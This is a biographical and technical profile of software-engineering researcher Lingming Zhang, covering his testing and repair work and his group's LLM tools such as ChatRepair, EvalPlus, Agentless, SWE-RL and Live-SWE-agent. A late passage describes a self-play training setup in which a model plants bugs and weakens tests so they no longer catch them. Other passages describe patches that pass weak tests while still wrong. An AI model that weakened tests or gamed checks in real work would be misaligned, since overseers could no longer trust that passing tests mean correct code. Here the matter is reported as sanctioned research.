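# Lingming Zhang: from software testing research to coding agents

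## Education, posts, students and honours

Lingming Zhang is an associate professor of computer science at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign who researches how computers can find and fix software bugs with little human help. He began by studying how good programmers' tests of their own code are, which tests to run first, and how to use failures to locate bugs. Since 2022 his group has worked mainly with language models. Zhang highlights the group's tools ChatRepair, which fixes bugs through a conversation with ChatGPT; Agentless, which resolves reported problems in software projects; and KNighter, which has a language model write programs that search code for bugs. The group has also contributed to several open models for code, including Magicoder and SWE-RL.

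A test suite is a collection of automated checks that a program must pass, and developers rerun it whenever they change the code. A patch is a change to the code, usually a small one meant to fix a bug. A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text or code to predict what comes next, and it can write new code the same way. A coding agent is a language model that chooses its own steps and uses tools, such as a command line, to read, run and change software. The test suite is often the only automatic check on whether a patch works, so a weak suite can let through a wrong patch written by a person or a model.

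Zhang credits his research with helping to detect more than 1,000 critical bugs and vulnerabilities in open-source projects and in software from companies such as Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA. Gorrie (2023) reported the same figure in *Zhang Honored with Grainger College of Engineering Dean's Award* in July 2023, before KNighter and several of the group's other language-model tools existed, so a good part of the total must come from older methods.

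### Training and posts

Zhang earned a bachelor's degree in computer science at Nanjing University in 2007 and a master's at Peking University in 2010, where Lu Zhang and Hong Mei advised him. His first papers date from 2009. Two of them are about how a developer can run the most useful tests first without a record of which parts of the program each test exercises.

He then moved to the University of Texas at Austin, where he completed a doctorate in software engineering under Sarfraz Khurshid in May 2014. His dissertation, *Unifying Regression Testing with Mutation Testing* (Zhang, 2014), connected two techniques that both deal with changes to a program. Regression testing reruns the tests after programmers edit their code, to check whether something that worked has broken. In mutation testing, a tool plants small artificial faults in the program to see how many of them the tests detect.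 Researchers had mostly studied the two separately, and Zhang argued that the methods of each could make the other more efficient or more useful. The dissertation brought together five conference papers from 2012 and 2013.

Darko Marinov of Illinois sat on Zhang's dissertation committee. In the acknowledgments, Zhang recalled Marinov staying up all night to revise drafts and wrote that "in my mind, he is always my co-advisor."

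The University of Texas at Dallas hired Zhang as an assistant professor in 2014. According to his CV, he gained tenure there in spring 2020, moved to Illinois the same year, again as an assistant professor, and became an associate professor in 2021. He still holds that rank. In 2022 he listed his research interests as software engineering and programming languages, particularly systems that predict, detect, locate and fix bugs. The Siebel School's *Lingming Zhang* page now lists AI for systems and security, language models and agents for code, and software engineering.

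Several researchers share his name. The public computer science bibliography dblp lists the Illinois researcher as *Lingming Zhang 0001*. By January 2026, his record there held 98 conference entries and 19 journal articles.

### Collaborators

Zhang has long worked with his early collaborators. He wrote most of the papers behind his dissertation with Khurshid, and after he left Austin the two worked on generating complicated test inputs for commercial software and on choosing which tests to rerun for large web services. They also shared a master's student, Mengshi Zhang, who adapted PageRank, the algorithm Google first used to rank web pages, to rank suspicious parts of a program. Khurshid later supervised Mengshi Zhang's doctorate at Austin.

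Marinov and Zhang first published together in 2011, on a tool for testing Java programs and on shrinking test suites by dropping redundant tests. In 2012 and 2013 they worked on the running time of mutation testing, which is long because a tool may have to rerun the tests for every planted fault. They returned to regression testing with studies in 2016 and 2019 of how to analyse a program, without running it, to pick the tests that a code change could affect. They have been colleagues at Illinois since 2020. Their joint papers there cover the order in which to run tests of a system's configuration (2021) and machine-learning software tests that pass or fail partly by chance (2023).

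The Peking connection is older still. Dan Hao was first author of a visual debugging tool that Zhang worked on in 2009. Hao and Lu Zhang were both coauthors of a 2024 study of two million patches, on how to choose which tests to run when a tool is repairing a program. Between 2009 and 2024, the three published repeatedly on test ordering, predicting the results of mutation testing, and fault localization, which ranks the parts of a program by how likely each is to contain the bug.

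Yiling Lou joined this circle in 2016. Lou led a 2019 study of repairing software that fails to build and the 2020 paper that introduced what the group calls unified debugging. Repair tools normally start from a ranking of suspicious code. Unified debugging also uses the results of attempted patches to improve that ranking, so even a failed repair can help a human find the bug. Lou has also followed Zhang into work on language models, with a 2024 survey of agents for software engineering and a 2025 paper on reducing false alarms in bug detection.

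Yuqun Zhang, a fellow student in Austin's software engineering track, finished a doctorate there in 2016 under Dewayne Perry, who also served on Lingming Zhang's dissertation committee. Yuqun Zhang is an assistant professor at the Southern University of Science and Technology in China. The two have tested self-driving systems with altered road scenes and looked for timing bugs in programs for graphics processors. Their joint work in 2022 and 2023 was mostly on fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs to make it fail.

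### Students

Three of Zhang's doctoral students worked with him in Dallas. Xia Li, who graduated in 2020, worked on fault localization and was first author of the paper on DeepFL, a system that uses one neural network to combine several kinds of evidence about a bug's location. The paper won a distinguished paper award in 2019. Li's first post was as a tenure-track assistant professor at Kennesaw State University.

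Lingchao Chen graduated in 2021 and went to Uber. Repair tools across the field may try a great many candidate patches, and they have to rerun the tests on each one. Chen (2022) addressed this problem by reducing the time spent testing the differences between versions of a program, an approach that also applied to mutation testing and to updates that break other software. Samuel Benton, who graduated in 2022 and went first to Shopify, studied what information a repair tool can get from running its patches, including the ones that fail.

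The Illinois students took the group into language models. Chunqiu Steven Xia arrived after an undergraduate degree at Toronto. In 2022 Xia and Zhang wrote a two-author paper, with Xia as first author, on repairing bugs with a language model that needed no special training for repair. Xia also led ChatRepair and the fuzzing tool Fuzz4All, shared the lead on Agentless, and in November 2025 released Live-SWE-agent, a coding agent that modifies itself while it works. Xia spoke at Georgia Tech's *SCS Faculty Candidate Seminar* in March 2026 and was still a final-year student at Illinois that July.

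Yuxiang Wei works more on training models than on building tools around them. As of June 2026, Wei was doing part-time research at FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research laboratory, alongside the doctorate. Wei led Magicoder and SelfCodeAlign, both about making good training examples for code models, and then SWE-RL, which trains a model by rewarding it for good solutions to problems from the history of open-source projects. At Meta, Wei also led the training of agents for Code World Model, an open model released in 2025. Zhang is one of its many coauthors.

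Jiawei Liu started in 2021 with deep learning compilers, which translate neural networks into code that chips can run efficiently. Liu built two tools, NNSmith and NeuRI, that generate valid but unusual networks to expose compiler bugs, and both won awards in 2023. The same year, Liu and Xia led a paper on stricter testing of code written by ChatGPT and other models. By Xia's count, users have downloaded its dataset a million times. Liu was a doctoral candidate in May 2025 and the first author of a paper that July on training models to write safer code.

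Yinlin Deng was first author of TitanFuzz, which uses a language model to write test programs for deep-learning libraries, and of a successor designed to produce more unusual programs. Deng also co-led Agentless with Xia. Deng's conference profile on Researchr lists Illinois as Deng's affiliation.

Chenyuan Yang, like Zhang, studied at Nanjing. According to Yang's *CV*, Yang began working with Zhang as a research intern in summer 2021, a year before starting the doctorate. Yang has worked mainly on systems software, and led KNighter and KernelGPT, a tool for fuzzing operating-system kernels. Yang reports more than 400 previously unknown bugs in machine-learning systems such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, and nine Linux kernel entries in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Yang was still a doctoral student in May 2026.

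Yicheng Ouyang, who finished a doctorate with Zhang in July 2025, kept working on the older problem of following data through a Java program to find and repair its faults (Ouyang, 2025, *Enhancing automated debugging for java programs through data-flow analysis*).

### Honours, funding and service

The largest early grant in Zhang's own name was a CAREER award, a five-year grant for junior faculty from the US National Science Foundation (NSF). He dates it to November 2019 and gives the amount as $519,819. It funded work on unified debugging across the languages that run on the Java virtual machine. Martin (2020) reported the award in *NSF Funds Automated Debugging Project at University of Texas Dallas* in June 2020, shortly before Zhang left Dallas. A smaller NSF grant in 2016 supported the use of machine learning to predict how effective tests are. Based on the grants listed in his CV, his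 personal share of funding totalled roughly $1.66 million by mid-2022. About $1.06 million of that came from the NSF, and the rest came from technology companies, including Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Kwai.

In 2021 he won the Early Career Researcher Award from ACM SIGSOFT, the software engineering group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computing. According to ACM SIGSOFT's *Early Career Researcher Award* page, candidates must normally be within seven years of their last degree. The group honoured him for his work on mutation testing, regression testing, fault localization and program repair, all done before he turned to language models. He sat on the award's selection committee in 2022 and 2024.

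Zhang said at the time that he wanted to help people "automatically eliminate all possible software bugs" (Seidlitz, 2021, *Three 2021 ACM SIGSOFT Award Winners with Ties to Illinois CS*). Seidlitz credited his research with doubling the speed of integration testing for Google Assistant and with putting automated repair into production at Alibaba, on systems with millions of lines of code. The department's own news service published the article, which does not explain how the companies measured the gains.

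In spring 2023, the Grainger College of Engineering at Illinois gave Zhang its $3,000 Dean's Award for Excellence in Research for his work over the previous five years. The ACM named him a Distinguished Member in its 2024 class, one of 56 people worldwide, for contributions to software quality assurance "and its synergy with machine learning." In an interview about that honour, *CS professor Lingming Zhang selected as ACM Distinguished Member* (Adams, 2025), he said that in almost two decades of research "I never saw such a transformative technology" as language models. He also complained that developers mostly train these models on finished code and leave out the reasoning and planning that produced it. In 2025, he received a Google Academic Research Award for work on vulnerability detection.

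Like his research, his professional service has moved toward AI. He was program co-chair of a software reliability conference in 2022 and of ASE 2025, one of the main conferences on automated software engineering. He was then general co-chair of LLM4Code 2026, a meeting on language models for code, and area chair for AI in analysis and testing at ISSTA 2026, a testing conference where he has published since 2012. Since 2021 he has led his department's research area covering programming languages, formal methods and software engineering.

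Up to spring 2022, Zhang's graduate special-topics course at Illinois covered advanced software testing and debugging. He has since taught one on software quality assurance with generative AI and another on software engineering with language-model agents. Illinois students have put him on the university's lists of excellent teachers several times, as students at Dallas did.

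## Judging tests and locating faults before language models

Zhang's early research was on mutation testing, which checks whether tests are good enough to catch mistakes, and regression testing, where the problem is choosing which tests to rerun after a change and in what order. Both can take a lot of computing time. In the dissertation, Zhang cited a company that needed seven weeks to run all the regression tests for one product.

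Suppose a tool makes 100 copies of a program and plants one small fault in each, such as a minus sign in place of a plus. Each faulty copy is called a mutant. A test detects a mutant if its result on the mutant differs from its result on the original program. If the program's tests detect 80 of the mutants, the mutation score is 80%. The other 20 either reveal gaps in the tests or behave exactly like the original, in which case no test could detect them. Researchers leave these equivalent mutants out of the score, so if there are 5 of them, the score rises to 80/95, or about 84%.

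With 100 mutants and 50 tests, a naive tool runs every test on every mutant, which takes 5,000 runs, and repeats them all after the next code change. If the change can affect only 10 of the tests, rerunning those on all 100 mutants takes 1,000 runs. It is hard to know which old results still hold, because a mutant's planted fault can make a test follow a path that it never takes in the original program.

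### Making mutation testing cheaper

Zhang, Marinov and colleagues (2012), in *Regression Mutation Testing*, built a tool that reuses results from the previous version of a program. The tool matches each new mutant with the same mutant in the old version, then checks which tests reach the planted fault, since a test that never reaches it cannot detect it. For the remaining pairs of mutant and test, it keeps the old result if the test runs no changed code before it reaches the planted fault and cannot reach changed code afterwards. The tool checks the first condition using a record of the test's normal run, and the second by analysing the possible paths through the program without running it.

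The paper's example is a small bank-account program with nine mutants and three tests, which makes 27 possible runs. Skipping tests that never reach a mutant's planted fault leaves 14 runs, and reusing old results leaves 7. One mutant sets the opening balance to zero. In the old version, a test that withdraws money passes on this mutant because the program pays out on credit and returns the usual success code. The new version returns a different code for withdrawals on credit, so the same test now detects the mutant. Without the mutation, this test never reaches the credit code, so a tool that looked only at that path would have wrongly reused the old result.

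For each mutant, the tool also runs the tests most likely to detect it first, because one detection is enough for the score. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on successive versions of six open-source Java programs, with 3,900 to 88,800 lines of code, and reported that it substantially reduced the work. The first version of a program still needs the full analysis, since there are no earlier results to reuse.

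Predictive mutation testing, which Zhang and colleagues at Peking University introduced in 2016, predicts whether tests would detect a mutant without running the mutant. A classifier learns from mutants whose outcome is already known, using features such as how often the tests run the altered statement and what kind of fault it contains. This is much faster, but the resulting score is only an estimate, and a wrong prediction can hide a gap in the tests.

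Zhang kept working on mutation after the group turned to language models. LEAM, a 2022 tool, uses a neural network trained on real bugs to plant faults that look more like programmers' mistakes. Its successor, LEAM++, appeared in 2025.

### Choosing and ordering tests

Developers want failing tests to run early. One standard strategy, "total," starts with the tests that cover the most code. Another, "additional," repeatedly picks the test that covers the most code not yet covered. In a 2013 paper with Dan Hao, Lu Zhang, Gregg Rothermel and Hong Mei, Lingming Zhang showed that the two strategies are opposite ends of a single scale.

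Their basic model gives each method, or named block of code, a weight of 1 and picks the test whose methods have the largest combined weight. It then multiplies the weights of those methods by 1 − p, where p is the estimated chance that a test exposes a fault in a method it runs. The result is the total strategy if p is 0, because the weights never change, and the additional strategy if p is 1, because the weights of covered methods drop to zero.

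Suppose test A runs methods 1 to 5, test B runs methods 1 to 4, and test C runs methods 6 and 7. A always goes first. With p = 0.4, B then has a weight of 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 against 2 for C, so B goes second. With p = 0.6, B's weight falls to 1.6, so C goes second. In the paper's experiments on Java programs, many of the values of p between 0 and 1 gave orderings that exposed faults sooner than either standard strategy. The authors also tried giving each method its own p.

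Zhang's single-author 2018 paper on hybrid regression test selection is about which tests to skip after a code change. A tool can quickly record which files each test uses, but then a change to one method triggers every test that uses the file. Recording individual methods selects fewer tests but takes more analysis. Zhang's tool combined the two levels and reduced testing time compared with selection by file alone.

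### Using planted faults to locate real ones

When a test fails, a developer still has to find the cause. The course slides *Software QA w/ Generative AI (CS598)* (Zhang, 2024) introduce fault localization with a short function that should return the middle of three numbers. One branch returns the second number where it should return the first, so the inputs 2, 1 and 3 give 1 instead of 2.

The usual way to find such a line is to compare the code that failing tests run with the code that passing tests run. A widely used formula, Ochiai, gives each statement the score f / √(F × (f + g)), where F is the number of failing tests, and f and g are the numbers of failing and passing tests that run the statement. Suppose this function has six tests, with the inputs (3,3,5), (1,2,3), (3,2,1), (5,5,5), (5,3,4) and (2,1,3), and only the last one fails. The faulty statement runs in that test and in one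 passing test, so it scores 1/√2, or about 0.71. Statements that run in all six tests score about 0.41, and the faulty statement ranks first.

This works less well in a large program, because a failing test also runs a lot of code unrelated to the failure. In 2013, Zhang, Lu Zhang and Khurshid used mutation to locate the cause more precisely. When tests fail after a developer has made many edits, their tool, FIFL, looks for the edits responsible. It plants faults in the code around each edit and checks which tests they affect. An edit becomes more suspicious if the faults planted there affect the tests that are now failing. FIFL combines this evidence with a score based on which tests run the edit. Lou, Ghanbari and colleagues credited FIFL with pioneering the use of mutation to locate regression bugs in *Can Automated Program Repair Refine Fault Localization?* (2019).

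DeepFL, an early use of neural networks in Zhang's research, learns from known bugs how to weigh test coverage, mutation results and other evidence. Much of the research on locating and repairing bugs uses Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs. The version most studies use has 395 bugs from six projects. When Lou and colleagues ran DeepFL on these bugs, it ranked a faulty method first for an average of 211 bugs over ten runs, while Ochiai did so for 117. DeepFL's advantage depends on having suitable past bugs to train on, which a new project may lack.

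### PraPR and the trouble with passing tests

Automated program repair fixes bugs without a human writing the code change. Ghanbari, Benton and Zhang (2019) reversed mutation testing to do this in *Practical Program Repair via Bytecode Mutation*. Their tool, PraPR, starts from a program that fails some of its tests and looks for a mutant that passes all of them.

PraPR first ranks suspicious code with Ochiai. It then applies every change on a fixed list to each statement that a failing test runs. These changes include replacing > with ≥, calling a different method, and adding a check for a missing value. PraPR drops any change to code that at least one failing test doesn't run, since the change could not make that test pass. For each remaining patch, it runs the failing tests first and abandons the patch if any of them still fails. Otherwise it runs the originally passing tests that use the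 changed code. A patch that passes all these tests goes on a list for a developer to inspect.

The changes are simple, so PraPR relies on trying many of them. It edits Java bytecode, the compiled form of a program, so it does not have to recompile for each patch. In their preprint, Ghanbari and Zhang (2018) reported that it tried 35,521 patches for one bug in Google's Closure compiler within an hour. PraPR can also repair programs in other languages that compile to Java bytecode. It correctly fixed 14 of 118 bugs in Kotlin programs.

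Researchers call a patch plausible if it passes all the available tests, even if it is wrong. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs* (2015) had already reported that repair tools produced plausible patches for 47 Defects4J bugs but correctly fixed only 9. PraPR found plausible patches for 148 of the 395 Defects4J bugs and correct ones for 43.

One of these bugs is in a numerical solver. The developer's fix changed how the solver calculates a target value. PraPR instead replaced a variable with a constant in a comparison elsewhere in the same method, and the program then passed every test. A mutant can survive mutation testing because of the same kind of gap in the tests, when it changes the code's behavior but no test fails.

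Ghanbari and colleagues judged correctness by comparing each patch by hand with the developer's fix. They accepted a patch only if the code was identical or they could show by simple reasoning that it did the same thing. In one accepted case, the developer had deleted a method that replaced an inherited one. PraPR kept the method but made it always call the inherited version, which has the same effect. The standard is strict, but the researchers were judging a tool they had built. They acknowledged that they might have misjudged some patches, and released all of them for others to check.

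How much PraPR helps a developer depends on how many patches the developer is willing to read. PraPR's first plausible patch was correct for 26 bugs and wrong for 122. The first plausible patch from CapGen, a rival that used patterns from past code to rank its patches, was correct for 21 and wrong for only 4. On 192 newer Defects4J bugs, however, PraPR correctly fixed 12, CapGen fixed 2, and SimFix, another leading tool, fixed none. The authors concluded that the more elaborate tools were fitted too closely to the familiar bugs. PraPR's rate of correct fixes also fell, from about 11% to 6%, which they attributed to most of the newer bugs needing several edits. PraPR makes only one edit per patch, chosen from a fixed list. AlphaRepair, the language-model tool that Xia and Zhang built in 2022, did not have this limit.

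### Learning from failed patches

Even incorrect patches helped locate bugs. For 50 of the 105 bugs (48%) that PraPR failed to fix, its top-ranked patch was in the same method as the developer's fix. Standard localization techniques ranked the right method first for at most 21% of these bugs. This finding led to the group's work on unified debugging.

The method that Lou and colleagues developed, ProFL, runs PraPR and sorts its patches by their effect on the tests:

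| Fixes a failing test | Breaks a passing test | Rank of the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 1 (best) |
| Yes | Yes | 2 |
| No | No | 3 |
| No | Yes | 4 |

Each method in the program gets the rank of its best patch, and Ochiai scores break ties. In the numerical solver, Ochiai had ranked the faulty method fourth, and the wrong but plausible patch moved it to first.

ProFL does not need a plausible patch to locate a fault. For a bug in the Closure compiler, PraPR's patch to the faulty method fixed two of the three failing tests but broke 401 others. The patches to the three methods that Ochiai had ranked higher fixed no failing tests, so ProFL moved the faulty method above them.

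Across the 395 bugs, ProFL ranked a faulty method first for 161, compared with 117 for Ochiai and 132 for the best existing method that combined coverage with mutation. The number fell to 141 when ordinary mutants replaced PraPR's patches, so some of the gain comes from using changes designed to make tests pass. ProFL's evidence helped much less when added to DeepFL, which was already strong, raising its average only from 211.0 to 216.8.

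Running every test on every patch took about 54 hours in total for one version of each of the six programs. Abandoning each patch at its first failed test, as repair tools normally do, cut the time to about two hours. With the failing tests run first, ProFL ranked a faulty method first for 169 bugs, slightly more than with complete results. This is probably because ProFL depends on the kind of effect a patch has, not on the exact number of tests affected.

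ProFL uses the results of patches already tried to help a person find the bug. *Self-Boosted Automated Program Repair* (2021) used the same kind of information to choose which patches the repair tool should test next.

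## Repairing code with language models and agents

Zhang's group began using language models to repair code shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Xia and Zhang posted the AlphaRepair paper that July. In October, Xia, Yuxiang Wei and Zhang posted *Practical Program Repair in the Era of Large Pre-trained Language Models* (2022), which studied larger models of several designs. Other researchers had already built repair tools with neural networks, but those tools learned from pairs of buggy and fixed code. Researchers found these pairs by searching project histories for changes labelled with words like "fix" or "bug", and many of those changes also contained unrelated edits.

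### AlphaRepair and ChatRepair

*Less Training, More Repairing Please* (Xia and Zhang, 2022) introduced AlphaRepair, a repair tool that was not trained on pairs of buggy and fixed code. It uses CodeBERT, a language model trained to predict hidden pieces of ordinary code. AlphaRepair hides the faulty line and has CodeBERT fill the gap. CodeBERT also receives the surrounding code and the faulty line itself, as a comment, because a fix often reuses parts of that line.

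A whole missing line can be filled in a huge number of ways, so AlphaRepair also tries hiding smaller pieces, such as the condition in an "if" statement or one argument of a method call. It fills each gap from left to right, one token (a word, symbol or fragment of a word) at a time, and keeps the 25 most likely versions at each step. CodeBERT's first probability estimates are rough because the later tokens are still hidden. Once a patch is complete, AlphaRepair hides each of its n new tokens again, one at a time, and records the probability pᵢ that CodeBERT gives to that token with all the others visible. The patch's score is the average of the logarithms of these probabilities, (1/n) × Σ log pᵢ. AlphaRepair then compiles the patches and runs the tests on them. Rescoring moved the correct patch from 612th place to 418th on average, so AlphaRepair still had many patches to test.

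AlphaRepair correctly fixed 74 of 391 bugs in the older part of Defects4J, compared with 68 for the best earlier tool. On 82 newer single-line bugs, it fixed 36, while the best other tool fixed 11. One of the newer bugs was in code that compares a name with a list of HTML tags, and the list was missing the tag "script". PraPR's preset list of changes could not have supplied that word, but CodeBERT produced it from the surrounding code.

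In these comparisons, the researchers gave the tools the location of the faulty line. When AlphaRepair relied on Ochiai's ranking of suspicious lines instead, it fixed 50 of the older bugs, one more than the best rival. As with earlier tools, a patch could pass the tests and still be wrong. AlphaRepair found patches that passed the tests for 109 of the older bugs, but correct ones for only 74.

AlphaRepair could not use the information from a failed test. *Keep the Conversation Going* (Xia and Zhang, 2023) introduced ChatRepair, a tool built on ChatGPT that sends this information back to the model. Its first message contains the faulty function, the name of the failing test, the error message and the line of the test that failed. ChatRepair then tests the patch that ChatGPT returns and, if it fails, reports what went wrong and requests another, usually for up to three rounds. One bug fix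 required the program to print a zero character as a backslash and three zeros. ChatGPT was unlikely to guess that format, but the failing test contained the exact string.

When a patch passes the tests, ChatRepair prompts ChatGPT for variations on it, because a plausible patch may be close to a correct one. For a bug in the Closure compiler, ChatGPT's first plausible patch checked whether a function was a constructor. The correct fix also had to allow for interfaces, which the tests did not cover, and one of the variations added that condition.

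ChatRepair correctly fixed 162 of 337 Defects4J bugs for $0.42 each. Without the test information or the conversation, ChatGPT fixed 105. As with AlphaRepair, the researchers supplied the location of each bug and judged by hand which patches were correct. Both tools are now of historical interest, since later systems have to find the faulty code themselves in whole projects.

Defects4J's bugs come from public projects, so the developers' fixes may be in a model's training data. Because CodeBERT's training data is known, Xia and Zhang could search it, and they found the developers' fixes for 15 of the 110 bugs that AlphaRepair had repaired. They then renamed variables and added empty statements to those 15 programs, and AlphaRepair still fixed all of them. This is weak evidence against memorization, because a model can reproduce a memorized fix even when the variable names change. A stricter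 test is to exclude the 15 bugs. AlphaRepair's lead on the older bugs then shrinks to 64 to 63, but it still leads 31 to 10 on the newer ones.

OpenAI has not published ChatGPT's training data, so the same check was impossible for ChatRepair. Xia and Zhang instead found that 77 of its 212 correct patches on the older bugs were identical to the developers' own. Some of these matches may be coincidences, since a short fix often has only one natural form, and a memorized fix need not be identical. The comparison with plain ChatGPT is more informative because both versions had the same training data. Memorization alone therefore cannot easily explain the 57 extra fixes, though it could have raised both totals.

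### EvalPlus

By 2023, most researchers were using HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises, to measure how well models write code. An answer counts as right if it passes all the tests for its exercise, and each exercise has 9.6 tests on average. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) raised that average to 764.1.

Their tool, EvalPlus, gives ChatGPT the reference solution to an exercise and has it write about 30 difficult inputs. It then makes many small changes to these inputs, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. EvalPlus runs the reference solution and the model's answer on every input and compares the results. For about half the exercises, the researchers also specified which inputs are valid, so that an answer would not fail because of an invalid one.

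One exercise is to return the items that two lists have in common, in sorted order. ChatGPT's code sorted the items and then converted them to a set, which does not keep their order. The code passed all of HumanEval's tests but failed one of the new ones.

GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, which means 20 of its 145 accepted answers were wrong. ChatGPT's fell from 73.2% to 63.4%. Two open models, versions of WizardCoder and Phind based on Meta's CodeLlama, had scored no better than ChatGPT on the original tests but beat it on the new ones. Liu and colleagues also found defects in 18 of HumanEval's own reference solutions. One, meant to check dates, rejected 31 December because of a missing pair of brackets.

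Running 764 tests per exercise is slow, so the group went back to shrinking test suites, a problem from Zhang's early research. Tests chosen to cover the same code as the full set gave GPT-4 a score of 86.0%, so they missed most of the wrong answers. Tests chosen by mutation testing of the reference solution brought the score down to 82.9%. The best single method was to keep the tests that had caught other models' mistakes, which gave 78.7%. Combining all three methods gave 78.0% with 16 tests per exercise.

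### Agentless

Each HumanEval exercise is a single function. SWE-bench, which other researchers introduced in 2023, uses real issues from Python projects on GitHub. A system receives the issue's text and the whole project, and has to change the code to pass tests the system has not seen. By 2024 most groups were using coding agents, which choose their own steps, for this task.

Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, questioned whether that was necessary. They argued that models of the time often misused tools, and that an agent might take 30 or 40 steps, which makes it hard to find where it went wrong. Models were also bad at noticing their own errors, so one wrong step could spoil everything after it. Agentless puts the model through a fixed procedure instead:

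1. **Locate.** The model sees the project's file names and picks the files most likely to need changes. A separate search adds files whose code resembles the text of the issue. The model then sees an outline of the top three files, with the names of their classes and functions, and narrows the choice to particular functions and lines. It makes this last choice four times.
2. **Repair.** For each of the four sets of locations, the model writes ten patches. Each patch gives a piece of existing code and its replacement, so the model does not have to rewrite the whole file.
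3. **Validate.** Agentless keeps the patches that break the fewest existing tests. The model also writes new tests meant to reproduce the issue, and Agentless picks one that does so on the original code. It drops patches that fail this test, unless they all do. It then submits the patch that occurs most often among those left, ignoring differences in spacing and comments.

With GPT-4o, Agentless resolved 96 of the 300 issues (32%) in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark, at an average cost of $0.70 per issue. This was the highest rate for any system with public code. SWE-agent, a well-known open agent, resolved 18% with the same model at $2.53 per issue. Several commercial systems did better, and the best resolved 43%, but most of their makers had not released enough detail for anyone to see how.

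Choosing among the patches was one of the hard parts. For 126 issues, at least one of the 40 patches was right, but Agentless chose a right one for only 96. The new tests were often wrong. Of the 213 that reproduced an issue on the original code, only 94 passed after the researchers applied the developers' fix. Even so, adding the tests raised the number of resolved issues from 81 to 96.

Xia and colleagues found that the commercial agents still did better on issues that gave no clue about where the problem was, probably because they could keep searching the code. The choice of model also mattered a great deal. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues that human developers had checked, Agentless resolved 38.8% with GPT-4o, while a system that gave tools to the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet resolved 49.0%.

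Supporters of agents based their case mainly on trust. *Agentic AI Software Engineers* (2025) argues that developers will not trust code from a language model alone, and that agents can help by using testing and analysis tools. It also accepts Agentless as an "AI software engineer" even though Agentless has no autonomy. Agentless runs tests too, so the two sides disagree less than the name suggests.

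OpenAI used Agentless to report the SWE-bench results of GPT-4o and o1, and DeepSeek did the same for its V3 and R1 models. Agentless follows a fixed procedure, which makes it easier to tell how much of a score is due to the model.

### Training models to write and repair code

ChatRepair and Agentless use existing models without further training. Magicoder, from December 2023, was an attempt to improve the models themselves. Training requires many exercises with solutions, and a model that invents them unaided tends to repeat itself. The group therefore gave a model random fragments of open-source code and had it write an exercise and solution inspired by each one. They then trained smaller models on the results.

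SWE-RL, from 2025, uses reinforcement learning to train a model to write patches. The model receives an issue from the history of an open-source project along with the relevant code, and is rewarded according to how closely the text of its patch matches the developers' own. Calculating this reward doesn't require installing the project or running its tests, so the method works for the many projects where that would be difficult. However, a correct patch receives too little reward if it is written differently from the developers', and a nearly identical patch receives almost the full reward even if it contains a fatal mistake.

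Meta trained its 32-billion-parameter Code World Model partly on records of what programs do as they run. The model combines reasoning with tool use, and it resolved about 65% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified when allowed extra computation for each one.

In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) started from an early version of Code World Model and trained it without human-written issues. Zhang is one of the nine authors, most of whom work at Meta, and they first posted the work in December 2025. A single model plays two roles. In the first, it explores a project, works out how to run the tests, plants a bug, and weakens the tests so that they no longer detect it. In the second, it tries to repair the bug, given the damaged project and the test changes needed to undo the weakening, which show what the code should do.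 It earns +1 if its repair passes all the tests and −1 if not.

The method checks each planted bug with inverse mutation testing, which evaluates the bug, whereas ordinary mutation testing evaluates the tests. The system restores the files the model changed one at a time, leaving the others damaged, and reruns the tests. If restoring any one of the files doesn't make at least one failing test pass, the system rejects the bug. This keeps the model from padding a bug with irrelevant changes, but it also rules out some real bugs, such as one where no failing test passes until two files are restored together.

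The reward for planting a bug depends on s, the share of repair attempts that succeed:

| Planted bug | Reward |
|---|---|
| Fails the checks | −1 |
| Never repaired, or always repaired | −0.8 |
| Sometimes repaired | 1 − 1.8s |

A bug that the model repairs in a quarter of its attempts therefore gets a reward of 0.55, and one that it repairs in three quarters gets −0.35. The formula is meant to encourage bugs that are hard but possible to fix, but a simpler reward that depended only on whether the bug passed the checks worked almost as well. The instructions for planting bugs mattered more. When Wei and colleagues just told the model to introduce a bug, it tended to make trivial one-line changes. It learned more when they had it remove large pieces of code or undo past changes to the project.

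Self-play raised the model's score by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set covering several programming languages. The model also outscored a version trained on human-written issues and tests from the same projects. Some of what it learned carried over to problems described in ordinary language, which the benchmarks use and the self-play training never did. These results cover only one fairly small model on two related benchmarks, and they fall far short of the superintelligence mentioned in the paper's title.

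### Live-SWE-agent

Sixteen months after Agentless, Xia and Zhang released an agent, *Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Models had become much better at using tools by then, which weakened the earlier case against agents. The researchers started from mini-SWE-agent, a program of about 100 lines that gives a model only a command line. They told the model that it could write its own tools as small scripts, and reminded it after every step to consider whether a new tool would help.

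Some of these tools are general. A standard command for replacing text reports success even if it finds nothing to replace, so an agent can miss that its edit failed. In one case the model wrote an editing tool that warns when this happens. Other tools suit a single issue. While working on a library catalogue, the model wrote a script to display the catalogue's specialised record files in readable form.

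The comparison with mini-SWE-agent shows how much the tools add on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Live-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 59.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 68.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.6% | 75.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 77.4% |

The reminders appear to help. On a sample of 50 issues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 resolved 62% without making tools, 64% with only the initial instructions, and 76% with the reminders as well. The sample probably exaggerates the benefit, since the same model gained 14 points on it but only 4.8 on the full set. Weak models can do worse when they make tools. GPT-5 nano fell from 44% to 14% on the sample, often because it got stuck in a loop.

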